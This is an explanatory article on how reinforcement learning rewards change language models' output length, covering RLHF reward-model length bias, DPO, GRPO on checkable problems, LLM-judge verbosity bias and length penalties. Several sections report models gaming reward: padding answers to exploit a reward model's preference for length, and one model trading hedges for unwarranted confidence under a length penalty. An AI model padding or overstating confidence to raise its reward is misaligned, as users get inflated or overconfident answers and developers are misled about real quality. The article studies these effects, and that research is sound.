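# Does reward make language models write more or less? Output length in RLHF and reasoning training

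## What does it mean for reward to push output length?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It also changes how much the model writes. Training on human preferences usually makes answers longer. Training on problems with checkable answers has made models' reasoning longer in some cases and shorter in others, and developers who want shorter outputs can subtract points for length. Long outputs cost more money and take more time to generate, but length itself matters less than what the added or removed text contributed.

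### How an output gets its length

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It builds its output by repeatedly predicting the next token from the text so far, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as a series of token choices that ends when the model emits a special end-of-sequence token or uses up its token budget. The length of an ordinary answer therefore depends on the chance of stopping at each token, and small changes in that chance add up. If it were 0.5% at every token, outputs would average 200 tokens. At 0.25%, they would average 400.

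Before reinforcement learning, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning to train a model to imitate example answers to prompts, and the model also learns the typical length of those answers. During reinforcement learning, researchers call the model the policy and each complete output they sample from it a rollout.

The score can come from a learned model or from a direct check on the output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. A verifiable reward comes from a check such as comparing the final answer with the known one or running tests on code. RLHF normally adds a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from a reference model. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which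 the reward model is accurate. The accuracy of a rule-based check does not depend on staying near that text, so developers often drop the penalty when they train reasoning models.

The algorithms work through the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than expected. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that rollout and a negative one lowers it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates the expected score with a learned value network and limits how far one update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value network. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and gives every token of rollout *i* the advantage

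Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a maths question. Two are correct and 100 tokens long, and the other two are wrong and 400 tokens long. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. The update makes everything in the short answers more likely, including stopping at token 100, even though the reward doesn't depend on length. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

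### Padding, brevity and abandonment

Take an invented task: list every prime number between 80 and 100. The answer is 83, 89 and 97.

One model strikes out the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 and finds the three primes, then defines a prime number, tests 82 and 84 again and repeats the list. If the reward favours answers that look thorough, this is *padding*, extra text that raises reward (or lowers the training loss) without improving the output. A second model strikes out the multiples in one line and gives all three primes. This is *brevity*, a shorter output that still does the whole task. A third model checks the numbers up to 90, lists 83 and 89, and stops. This is *abandonment*, ending a task or a promising line of reasoning before it is complete, although more work would have helped.

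The second and third answers might both be 30 tokens long, so a chart of mean length during training would show the same fall for either. The mean also doesn't show how lengths are distributed. A mean of 150 tokens can come from answers that are all about 150 tokens long, or from a set in which half are 290 tokens long and half stop after 10.

Measuring accuracy as well as length catches the missing 97, but it does not catch every loss. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) fine-tuned the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B on its own shortest correct samples. This is not reinforcement learning, but it selects for the same thing. Lorup interrupted each reasoning trace every 2,048 tokens, forced an answer, and found the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. Reasoning past that point counts as slack. On two of the test sets, 86% of the reasoning tokens that the new model saved were slack,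 and across 8,983 problems its accuracy stayed within a point of the original's at a budget of 32,000 tokens. But when Lorup let the truncated traces run on to 80,000 tokens, the shortened model solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems than the original, 15 of them in competition mathematics. The 95% interval runs from 1 to 49, so the loss may be small. The drop in mean length seems to have been mostly brevity, with some lost work that the usual test budget did not show.

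Slack is also not quite the same as padding, because a check that leaves the answer unchanged may still have been worth making. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that about half of all reasoning tokens come after the model's predicted answer has last changed, which is close to Lorup's 54% to 64% for the original model. Both figures rely on hindsight, since the last change can only be identified once the reasoning is complete. When Lorup stopped the original model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, its accuracy on the hard set fell by 9.2 points, because it would later have revised some of those answers.

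Another approach is to look at what kind of text disappears. *PACE* (2026), which presents a method for compressing reasoning, used a second model to label the steps in its traces. Over training, the share of steps that advanced the solution rose from 61.5% to 72.5%, while the shares of reflection and verification fell. This is some evidence for brevity, but it doesn't show whether the lost checks were needed.

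Traces in which a model gives up can also be long. *TopoBench* (2026), a benchmark of topological puzzles, analyzes 900 traces from the model DeepSeek V3.2. The 464 traces in which the model explicitly gave up averaged 42,425 tokens, compared with 21,801 for the correct ones, and the shortest had 22,305. Harder puzzles lead to both longer traces and more giving up, and many of these traces were close to the token limit, so some had little room left to continue. Still, they show that abandonment can't be identified just by looking for low token counts.

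### The covariance rule

There is a simple prediction for which way reward will move mean length. Fix one prompt. Let p₀(y) be the starting probability of answer y and R(y) its reward. Training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution p that maximises

E[R] − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p₀),

where E[R] is the average reward under p and KL measures the distance from p₀. Exactly one distribution does this:

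pᵦ(y) = p₀(y) · exp(βR(y)) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Every answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The number β is the strength of the push: a weak penalty means a large β. (Some authors use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the reciprocal.) Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short derivation and notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered a result already familiar in physics and control theory.

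Real training only approximates this. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call it a simplifying assumption. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, expect algorithms like PPO to come close when they run near convergence with a flexible enough model. When developers drop the KL penalty, β has no fixed value and is best read as a rough indication of how far training has gone.

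Shapira and colleagues wanted to know when training makes a model more inclined to agree with its user, but their result holds for any bounded property of an answer. Length L is one, since the token budget caps it. Increasing β slightly changes each answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the current average. The mean length therefore changes at the rate

d E[L] / dβ = E[L · (R − E[R])] = Cov(L, R),

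where the averages and the covariance are those of the current distribution pᵦ. In words: training moves probability from answers with below-average reward to answers with above-average reward. If the gainers are longer than the losers, the mean goes up. Adding the same bonus to every answer does nothing.

An invented example has three possible answers of different lengths. In the first version, the rewards from shortest to longest are 0, 0.5 and 1. In the second, they are 1, 0.5 and 0.

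| Answer length | Starting probability | Probability at β = 1, long answers rewarded | Probability at β = 1, short answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.662 |
| 200 tokens | 0.30 | 0.322 | 0.241 |
| 400 tokens | 0.20 | 0.353 | 0.097 |
| Mean length | 190 | about 238 | about 153 |

At the start, the average of length times reward is 110 in the first version, and the product of the two averages is 190 × 0.35 = 66.5. The covariance is the difference, 43.5, so mean length begins to rise at 43.5 tokens per unit of β. By β = 1 it has risen by about 48 tokens, slightly more than 43.5, because the covariance grows as β increases. With the rewards reversed, the initial rate is −43.5, but mean length falls by only about 37 tokens by β = 1, because probability concentrates on the shortest answer and less remains to shift.

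The starting covariance determines whether mean length rises or falls only when β is small. Shapira and colleagues point out that as β grows, a few rare answers with very high rewards can come to dominate and reverse the trend. Using the same three lengths, suppose the 100-token answer earns a reward of 0.8, the 200-token answer earns 0.5, half of the 400-token answers earn 1, and the other half earn 0. The starting covariance is −13.5, and at β = 1 the mean has dropped from 190 to about 181. By β = 10 it has climbed to about 278, because nearly all the probability is now on the 100-token answer and the 400-token answers that earn 1.

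The formula doesn't account for why the long answers score well, so the mean rises to 238 whether they contain reasoning that the short ones lack or the reward model simply favors length. In the reversed case, the mean falls to 153 whether the 100-token answers are complete but concise or are short because they leave out work that the reward fails to check.

### Why the prompt has to stay fixed

The covariance has to be taken among answers to the same prompt, because the policy can only shift probability among those answers. Suppose answers to an easy question run to about 100 tokens and are nearly all right, while answers to a hard one run to about 1,000 and are nearly all wrong. If we pool the answers, length and reward have a strongly negative covariance, even though the longer answers to the hard question may well be better than the shorter ones.

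Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 answers per question from four reasoning models and split the questions into thirds by success rate. On mathematics, the hardest third took up to 2.9 times as many tokens as the easiest. One model, R1-32B, averaged 15,700 tokens on the hardest third and 5,300 on the easiest, but within the hardest third its wrong answers were only about a tenth longer than its right ones. Much of the relation between length and error across all questions therefore comes from difficulty, because harder questions lead to both longer answers and more errors.

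Difficulty does not fully explain why shorter answers are more often right. On the mathematics tests, choosing the shortest of the 20 answers to each question beat choosing one at random by 2.2 to 15.7 points, depending on the model. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) removed the effect of difficulty more directly. They drew 16 traces per question from ten models, subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness, and correlated what remained. For most models, shorter traces were still more often right. They left out questions whose traces were all right or all wrong, which fits the rule that the covariance between reward and length is zero where reward does not vary.

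A covariance can also miss a nonlinear relation. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured length relative to the correct answers to each question and found that it mattered mainly on questions the model could solve some of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct answer and fell on either side. In such cases, the pressure to lengthen short answers can cancel the pressure to shorten long ones, so the mean length may hardly change even though length matters a good deal.

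*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) leaves open whether hard questions lead to long answers or long answers introduce errors. The difference matters when deciding whether to cut reasoning short, but not when predicting mean length under the idealised tilt. For a fixed prompt, the tilt shifts probability toward answers that score well, regardless of why they do.

It is less clear how well the sign of the covariance between length and reward predicts changes in output length in real training. The prediction seems to fit RLHF, since Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that reward-model scores rose with length and that outputs grew in training. It seems to fit verifiable rewards less well. Shorter answers to the same question tend to be the correct ones, which would favour shorter reasoning, but Liu, Chen and colleagues note that the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero,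 a well-known model trained this way, grew steadily longer. This does not yet refute the prediction, because the measurements above come from models that had already learned to reason at length, and the covariance may be different at the start of training. A network also shares its weights across prompts, so a habit it acquires on one question can spread to others. And Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, identify a separate preference for length within the loss function.

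## Why do learned reward models make answers longer?

By the covariance rule, a reward model makes answers longer if it tends to give higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt. Reward models learn this tendency even though developers rarely ask anyone to reward length. The experiments that found its cause date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so they are best read as history. But the growth in length has continued. In 2026, an ordinary training run against a newer reward model doubled the length of a chat model's answers.

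### What PPO gained from longer answers

Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to each of three preference datasets, then used PPO to train Llama-7B, an early open model, against each reward model. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes standing in for preferences. RLCD contains dialogues in which a model wrote both the better and the worse reply, following different instructions for each.

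| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of ordinary PPO over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Mean tokens with length as the only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |

Generation stopped at 256 tokens, so on Stack the trained model seems to have run into the limit almost every time.

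To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. Suppose training raises the average score of short answers from 0 to 0.1 and of long answers from 1 to 1.1, while the share of long answers grows from 20% to 80%. The overall average rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Higher scores at a given length account for 0.1 of that increase, and writing long answers more often accounts for the other 0.6. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, of which only 0.02 came from higher scores within buckets.

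The method is less reliable on WebGPT and Stack, where the lengths before and after training barely overlap, so few buckets contain answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with triple the KL penalty, which on WebGPT kept the answers much closer to their original length. The shares not due to length were 15%, 57% and 19%, similar to the original results. Stack's higher share may partly reflect the token limit, since its answers were already long before training and the policy had little room to gain reward by lengthening them.

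The researchers then threw away the reward model and rewarded length alone:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|,

where L is a target length. For WebGPT, L was 156 tokens, so a 78-token answer earned 0.5, a 156-token answer earned 1 and a 234-token answer earned 0.5 again. This reward carries no information about whether an answer is true or even on topic. Yet a panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's about as often as it preferred those of ordinary PPO.

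The panel's preference for long answers doesn't fully explain the win rates of the policy trained on length. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, these were longer than the trained policy's answers (141 tokens against 118 on WebGPT, and 117 against 98 on RLCD) but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, so training had changed something besides length. The KL penalty seems to matter, because without it the win rates on those two sets dropped to 53% and 51% even though the answers grew longer still. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that the penalty rules out padding such as repetition and leaves the policy with more descriptive text. Either way, a formula that only counts tokens achieves a win rate of 56%, so a win rate of 58% is poor evidence that a reward model has taught a policy anything about quality.

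### Attempts to stop the growth

If the growth were a quirk of PPO, changing PPO should remove it. Singhal and colleagues tried the heavier KL penalty, a running normalization of the reward, and a rule that swapped out any rollout above a length threshold. They also tried an explicit length penalty,

R′ = R + (1 − len(y)/N) · σ,

with N set near the starting model's mean length and σ a moving average of the reward's standard deviation. An answer of length N keeps its score, and one twice as long loses a full standard deviation.

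The length penalty trained successfully only on RLCD, where answers averaged 72 tokens, still above the starting 59. On WebGPT and Stack the reward failed to rise, and several variants of the penalty failed in similar ways. Replacing long rollouts worked only on WebGPT. Every modified PPO run that did train ended with longer answers than the starting model and a lower reward than ordinary PPO. The failures suggest that PPO could do little to raise the reward without lengthening answers, though badly tuned penalties could also produce them.

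Some of these runs also suggest how much of the added text was padding. On WebGPT, normalizing the reward cut the mean length from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time, so the extra hundred or so tokens per answer made no difference they could detect. On RLCD, the same change shortened answers from 94 tokens to 82, and they won only 41% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, so the missing text, or something lost along with it, mattered there.

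### How a slight bias in the data becomes a strong one

Since changes to PPO didn't remove the growth in length, the researchers examined the reward models. They sampled eight answers to each prompt and correlated length with reward within each set, which is the fixed-prompt comparison that the covariance rule requires. The average correlations were 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

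The preference data were much less lopsided. Always guessing that the longer answer won would have been right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. To explain the difference, Singhal and colleagues recorded the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each pair over several epochs of reward-model training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned almost nothing from them. The pairs it did separate confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer had won. When it was confidently wrong, the shorter answer had usually won. Length is easy to detect and predicts the winner slightly more often than not, so the model comes to rely on it when better signals are hard to learn from noisy data.

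They then altered the preference data and trained new reward models and policies. *Balancing* removes pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. *Random pairing* adds pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt. *Low-confidence pairs* keeps about half of the data, the pairs on which the first reward model had low confidence. Each cell gives the correlation between length and reward, then the mean length after PPO.

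| Preference data | WebGPT (start: 100) | Stack (start: 203) | RLCD (start: 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72, 230 tokens | 0.55, 257 tokens | 0.67, 94 tokens |
| Balancing | −0.13, no successful run | −0.09, 148 tokens | 0.62, 82 tokens |
| Random pairing | 0.35, 139 tokens | 0.37, 256 tokens | 0.43, 112 tokens |
| Low-confidence pairs | 0.67, 141 tokens | 0.31, 244 tokens | 0.57, 97 tokens |

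In all eleven runs that trained successfully, answers got longer when reward correlated positively with length and shorter when it correlated negatively. Ten of the correlations were positive. The eleventh, for Stack after balancing, was just below zero, and answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148. The simulated annotators preferred these shorter answers to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. A separate reward model for harmlessness also correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer, perhaps because a refusal is both short and harmless.

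The correlation between reward and length is a poor predictor of how much length changes. On RLCD, random pairing cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but answers got longer than before. This is consistent with the rule, because the covariance also depends on how widely lengths and rewards vary.

Training on balanced data lowered the WebGPT reward model's agreement with held-out human preferences from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation between reward and length, so the model must have learned to favor longer answers from something other than a simple imbalance in the pairs.

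Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe the problem as confounding in *Loose lips sink ships*. Length correlates with the features people care about, and annotators may also prefer length itself. A reward model can then fit the labels by relying on length and still do well on held-out data from the same source. The error shows up later, when PPO produces answers unlike those in the data.

Their remedy trains two networks together on the same preferences and combines their scores. One has seven billion parameters, and the other has 560 million and receives inputs with random noise added, which is meant to obscure the meaning but not the length. The small network should learn whatever length alone can explain, so that the large one doesn't. The researchers then discard the small network and train the policy against the large one. With a policy based on Alpaca, an early instruction-following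 model, ordinary PPO raised mean length from 513 to 689, while PPO with the corrected reward model raised it to 586, less than half the increase. (The unit is probably characters, since outputs could not exceed 512 tokens.)

### Growth without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a reward model and without sampling during training. It works directly on the pairs, making each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A reward is still implicit in the result. Rearranging the formula for pᵦ gives

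R(y) = (1/β) · log(pᵦ(y)/p₀(y)) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every answer to the prompt. Any policy trained this way is therefore the ideal response to some reward, and researchers can compute that reward and examine it.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in their dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in their summarization data. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Singhal and colleagues also found that DPO lengthened answers on all three of their datasets, for example from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT.

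Park and colleagues found little or no relation between the implicit reward and length on the answers in the preference dataset. On answers that the trained policy wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. A developer who checked for length bias only on the preference data would have found almost none, because most of the bias appeared in answers longer than any that people had compared.

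Park and colleagues also tracked the dialogue model through training. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. After that, answers kept getting longer but the win rate did not improve. A version with a length term in its loss improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate, with answers little more than half as long. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favor long ones, so its bias probably doesn't explain the advantage of the shorter answers.

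### Newer reward models

Developers now build reward models with this problem in mind, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math questions. Each question had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer, written by a model (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. An older model based on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer much more often when it was wordy. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise incorrect answer to a wordy correct one.

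The correlation between reward and length within each prompt has also weakened. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, with 64 candidate answers per prompt. The 2023 reward models had reached 0.55 to 0.72, although on different prompts and with different policies.

Training against a reward model that penalizes wordy math answers can still make a model's answers longer. Fein and colleagues found this penalty in several reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models against that reward model, with the Qwen3 models' separate thinking mode switched off. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a test made of difficult user requests, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 1,171 tokens per answer to 2,343.

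This is probably partly because a reward model's length bias varies with the kind of prompt. The wordy math answers contained nothing new, whereas a longer answer to an open-ended request usually adds points, examples or caveats, which can look like quality. The same Skywork model's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length on RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, though that figure pools different prompts. A small correlation can also have a large effect when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weak. Li and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in the 2023 PPO runs, although the comparison is rough because the rewards are on different scales. The DPO results show that the bias can also be stronger among the answers a model gives later in training than among those it gives at the start.

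Li and colleagues prevented the growth by rescaling the reward:

R′ = R / (1 + α · length / mean length in the group).

Because the factor multiplies the reward, a bad answer gains almost nothing from being short. For chat training, α was only 0.00133, so an answer twice as long as the group's average lost about 0.13% of its reward compared with one of average length. Such a small discount probably works because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all the answers in a group score nearly the same, a tiny difference in length can decide which ones count as above average. Consistent with this, length first rose during training and then fell back.

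| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score (length-controlled) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, start | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, start | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

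The AlpacaEval score is statistically corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers, but the Arena-Hard-Auto score here is not. For the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 6, as we would expect if the model were padding its answers. The larger model improved on both tests under GRPO, but the rescaled reward produced slightly higher scores with half the tokens, so the improvement did not depend on the extra text.

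When a model writes its reasoning separately from its answer, sometimes only the answer gets longer. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a mixture of checkable problems and open-ended requests, using a reward model to score the open-ended ones. On those requests, the visible answers quickly grew longer while the thinking before them stayed about the same length. The researchers then added one penalty for answers much longer than the thinking and another for answers above 1,024 tokens. With both penalties, thinking and answers grew together. The researchers take this as a sign of more deliberate reasoning, but a model can also avoid the first penalty by writing more thinking, whether or not it is useful. When they trained on open-ended requests alone, both thinking and answers grew sharply after about 50 steps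 despite the penalties, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150.

### Model judges

The language models that developers use as judges may also favor longer answers. Judges label preference data, and in most of these experiments they also decide whether the longer answers were better, so a judge biased toward length can both cause padding and rate it as an improvement.

Recent measurements disagree about how strongly LLM judges favor longer answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that when four judges compared summaries of the same article and reached a decision, they chose the longer one about 74% of the time, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 judges it tested, while the once notorious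 bias toward answers in a particular position had almost disappeared. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and no judge scored above 0.011. It used a single rubric and one way of measuring length differences, and warns against generalizing from them.

Much of the disagreement may come from what the extra words contain. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared some answers with versions padded with filler, and others with truncated copies. In the filler pairs, Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the longer version, with bias scores of +0.44 and +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. In the truncated pairs, where the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Only the filler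 pairs can distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness, because both favor the longer answer in the truncated pairs.

### Are the longer answers better?

A reward model's preference for long answers can be correct, because an answer that covers more of what the user asked is usually longer.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) provides the best support for this objection. Six model judges graded answers against lists of required points. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, about as strong as the link between length and reward in the 2023 reward models. But among the models that wrote the answers, those that habitually wrote around 230 characters averaged almost the same score as those that habitually wrote around 520 (0.875 and 0.868). Length was a proxy for the number of points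 covered. By the covariance rule, a policy trained on such grades could also write more at first. The added text would be informative as long as it covered missing points, but once an answer covered every point on the list, further text would not raise its grade.

A test that separates informative length from padding has to change one and hold the other fixed, as the filler pairs do. The nearest equivalent for a trained policy is to remove the added length and check whether the answers lose anything of value.

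A single answer often contains both. One WebGPT question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO, Llama-7B chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then explained why a magnet could not separate the other three mixtures. Another question asked why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered with one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote a long paragraph that ended by saying it was mostly a matter of "choice and comfort."

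Most of the evidence on whole policies suggests that much of the added length was padding. This evidence includes the results from WebGPT, DPO and Qwen3, and a human evaluation in which the shorter answers from Shen and colleagues' corrected model had a win rate of 57.5% against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half. The annotators judged only a limited number of answers, however, and the correction may have improved more than length. The other comparisons rely on model judges, but any bias those judges have toward length should have worked against the shorter answers that won.

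Developers who cut the extra length with a flat penalty may make the model less accurate and more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the same Skywork reward model and subtracted a fixed amount for every 100 tokens. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the fact itself, fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Runs without the penalty showed neither effect. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty led the model to gain reward through confidence instead of length, because hedges take up tokens and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher anyway. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out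 the fact before stating it.

Correcting a reward model's scores for length can leave them favoring short answers, and the usual check, which pools all prompts, does not reveal this. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts scores for length after the reward model has been trained. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. Within single prompts, the corrected correlation was negative for all four of the modern reward models they tested, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. Training a policy on those scores would initially push it toward short answers, whether or not they were complete.

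## Does rewarding only correct answers make reasoning longer?

In early 2025, rewarding correct answers seemed to make reasoning longer. DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been fine-tuned on example answers. Fixed rules rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. During training, its reasoning grew longer and it began to go back and correct itself, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment." R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters, so it was unclear whether smaller models would do the same.

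In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with ten base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used GRPO on about 8,000 maths problems per run and gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They left out the usual points for formatting because strict formatting rules had discouraged exploration and often led to overthinking. Outputs grew markedly longer in nine of the ten models. DeepSeek-Math-7B's outputs grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 training iterations.

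| Base model | Average accuracy before | After | Change in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% | 29.2% | Four times as long, with much more checking |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | Longer, with checking and backtracking where there had been almost none |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | Slightly longer, with little change in behavior |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% | 18.6% | Longer, partly through gibberish |
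| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 59.5% | No marked growth |

The averages cover six maths benchmarks. (Zeng and colleagues describe DeepSeek-Math-7B's improvement as more than threefold, but these averages give a factor of about 2.6.) Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one model whose responses did not get noticeably longer, gained 22.3 points, more than any of the others. A model can therefore get much better at maths under this reward without writing noticeably more.

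### Why correctness might pay for length

The usual explanation is that longer reasoning leaves room for checking and second attempts. The reward doesn't depend on length, but if checking leads to more correct answers, training makes checking more common, which makes the outputs longer.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 40% of its first attempts, and each attempt takes 200 tokens. Now suppose it also spends 100 tokens checking its answer, always notices if the answer is wrong, and then makes one more 200-token attempt with the same chance of success. Its accuracy rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%, and its mean length rises to 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 500 = 420 tokens. Under GRPO, rollouts with a check would have a higher average advantage than rollouts without one, so training would make checking more common and the mean length would more than double.

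Some of the growth in output length in SimpleRL-Zoo fits this account. The paper used GPT-4o to label the behaviors in each model's answers to olympiad problems. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of answers with verification or backtracking rose from almost nothing to about 50%. In one example, the trained model substituted its solution back into the original expression, found that it failed, and tried another. In DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, verifying answers and listing cases became three to four times as common, roughly in step with output length. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models already checked their work often before training. Their behavior hardly changed, and their outputs lengthened only slowly.

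The new behavior also seems to have helped with problems the model could rarely solve before. On two competition tests, Zeng and colleagues gave Mistral-Small-24B up to 128 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained model solved 13 to 30 percentage points more problems than the base model, depending on the number of attempts. Solutions that the base model almost never produced had become fairly common. Estimating the covariance between length and reward from a few early rollouts could easily miss such solutions.

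But length can also grow because training has become unstable. Zeng and colleagues warn that a model may repeat itself until it reaches the token limit, which raises the mean length without adding any reasoning. They therefore tracked the share of outputs cut off by the limit and the average length of those that ended normally. For most models, fewer than 5% of outputs hit the limit and the rest grew steadily longer, which suggests that runaway repetition did not cause the growth. Mistral-7B hit the limit often, and its outputs contained incoherent text in several languages. Its average accuracy had still more than tripled, so a chart of rising length and accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

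### Right answers are usually the shorter ones

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found that right answers were shorter on average than wrong ones in all twelve of their comparisons. We might expect the opposite if longer reasoning produces more right answers. Each cell gives the mean length in tokens of right answers, then of wrong ones.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | MMLU-STEM |
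|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

The two R1-Distill models learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and the other two are ordinary chat models. MATH500 and AIME contain maths problems, and MMLU-STEM contains multiple-choice questions on science and maths. The difference is large for the R1-Distill models and almost zero for Phi-4 on MMLU-STEM.

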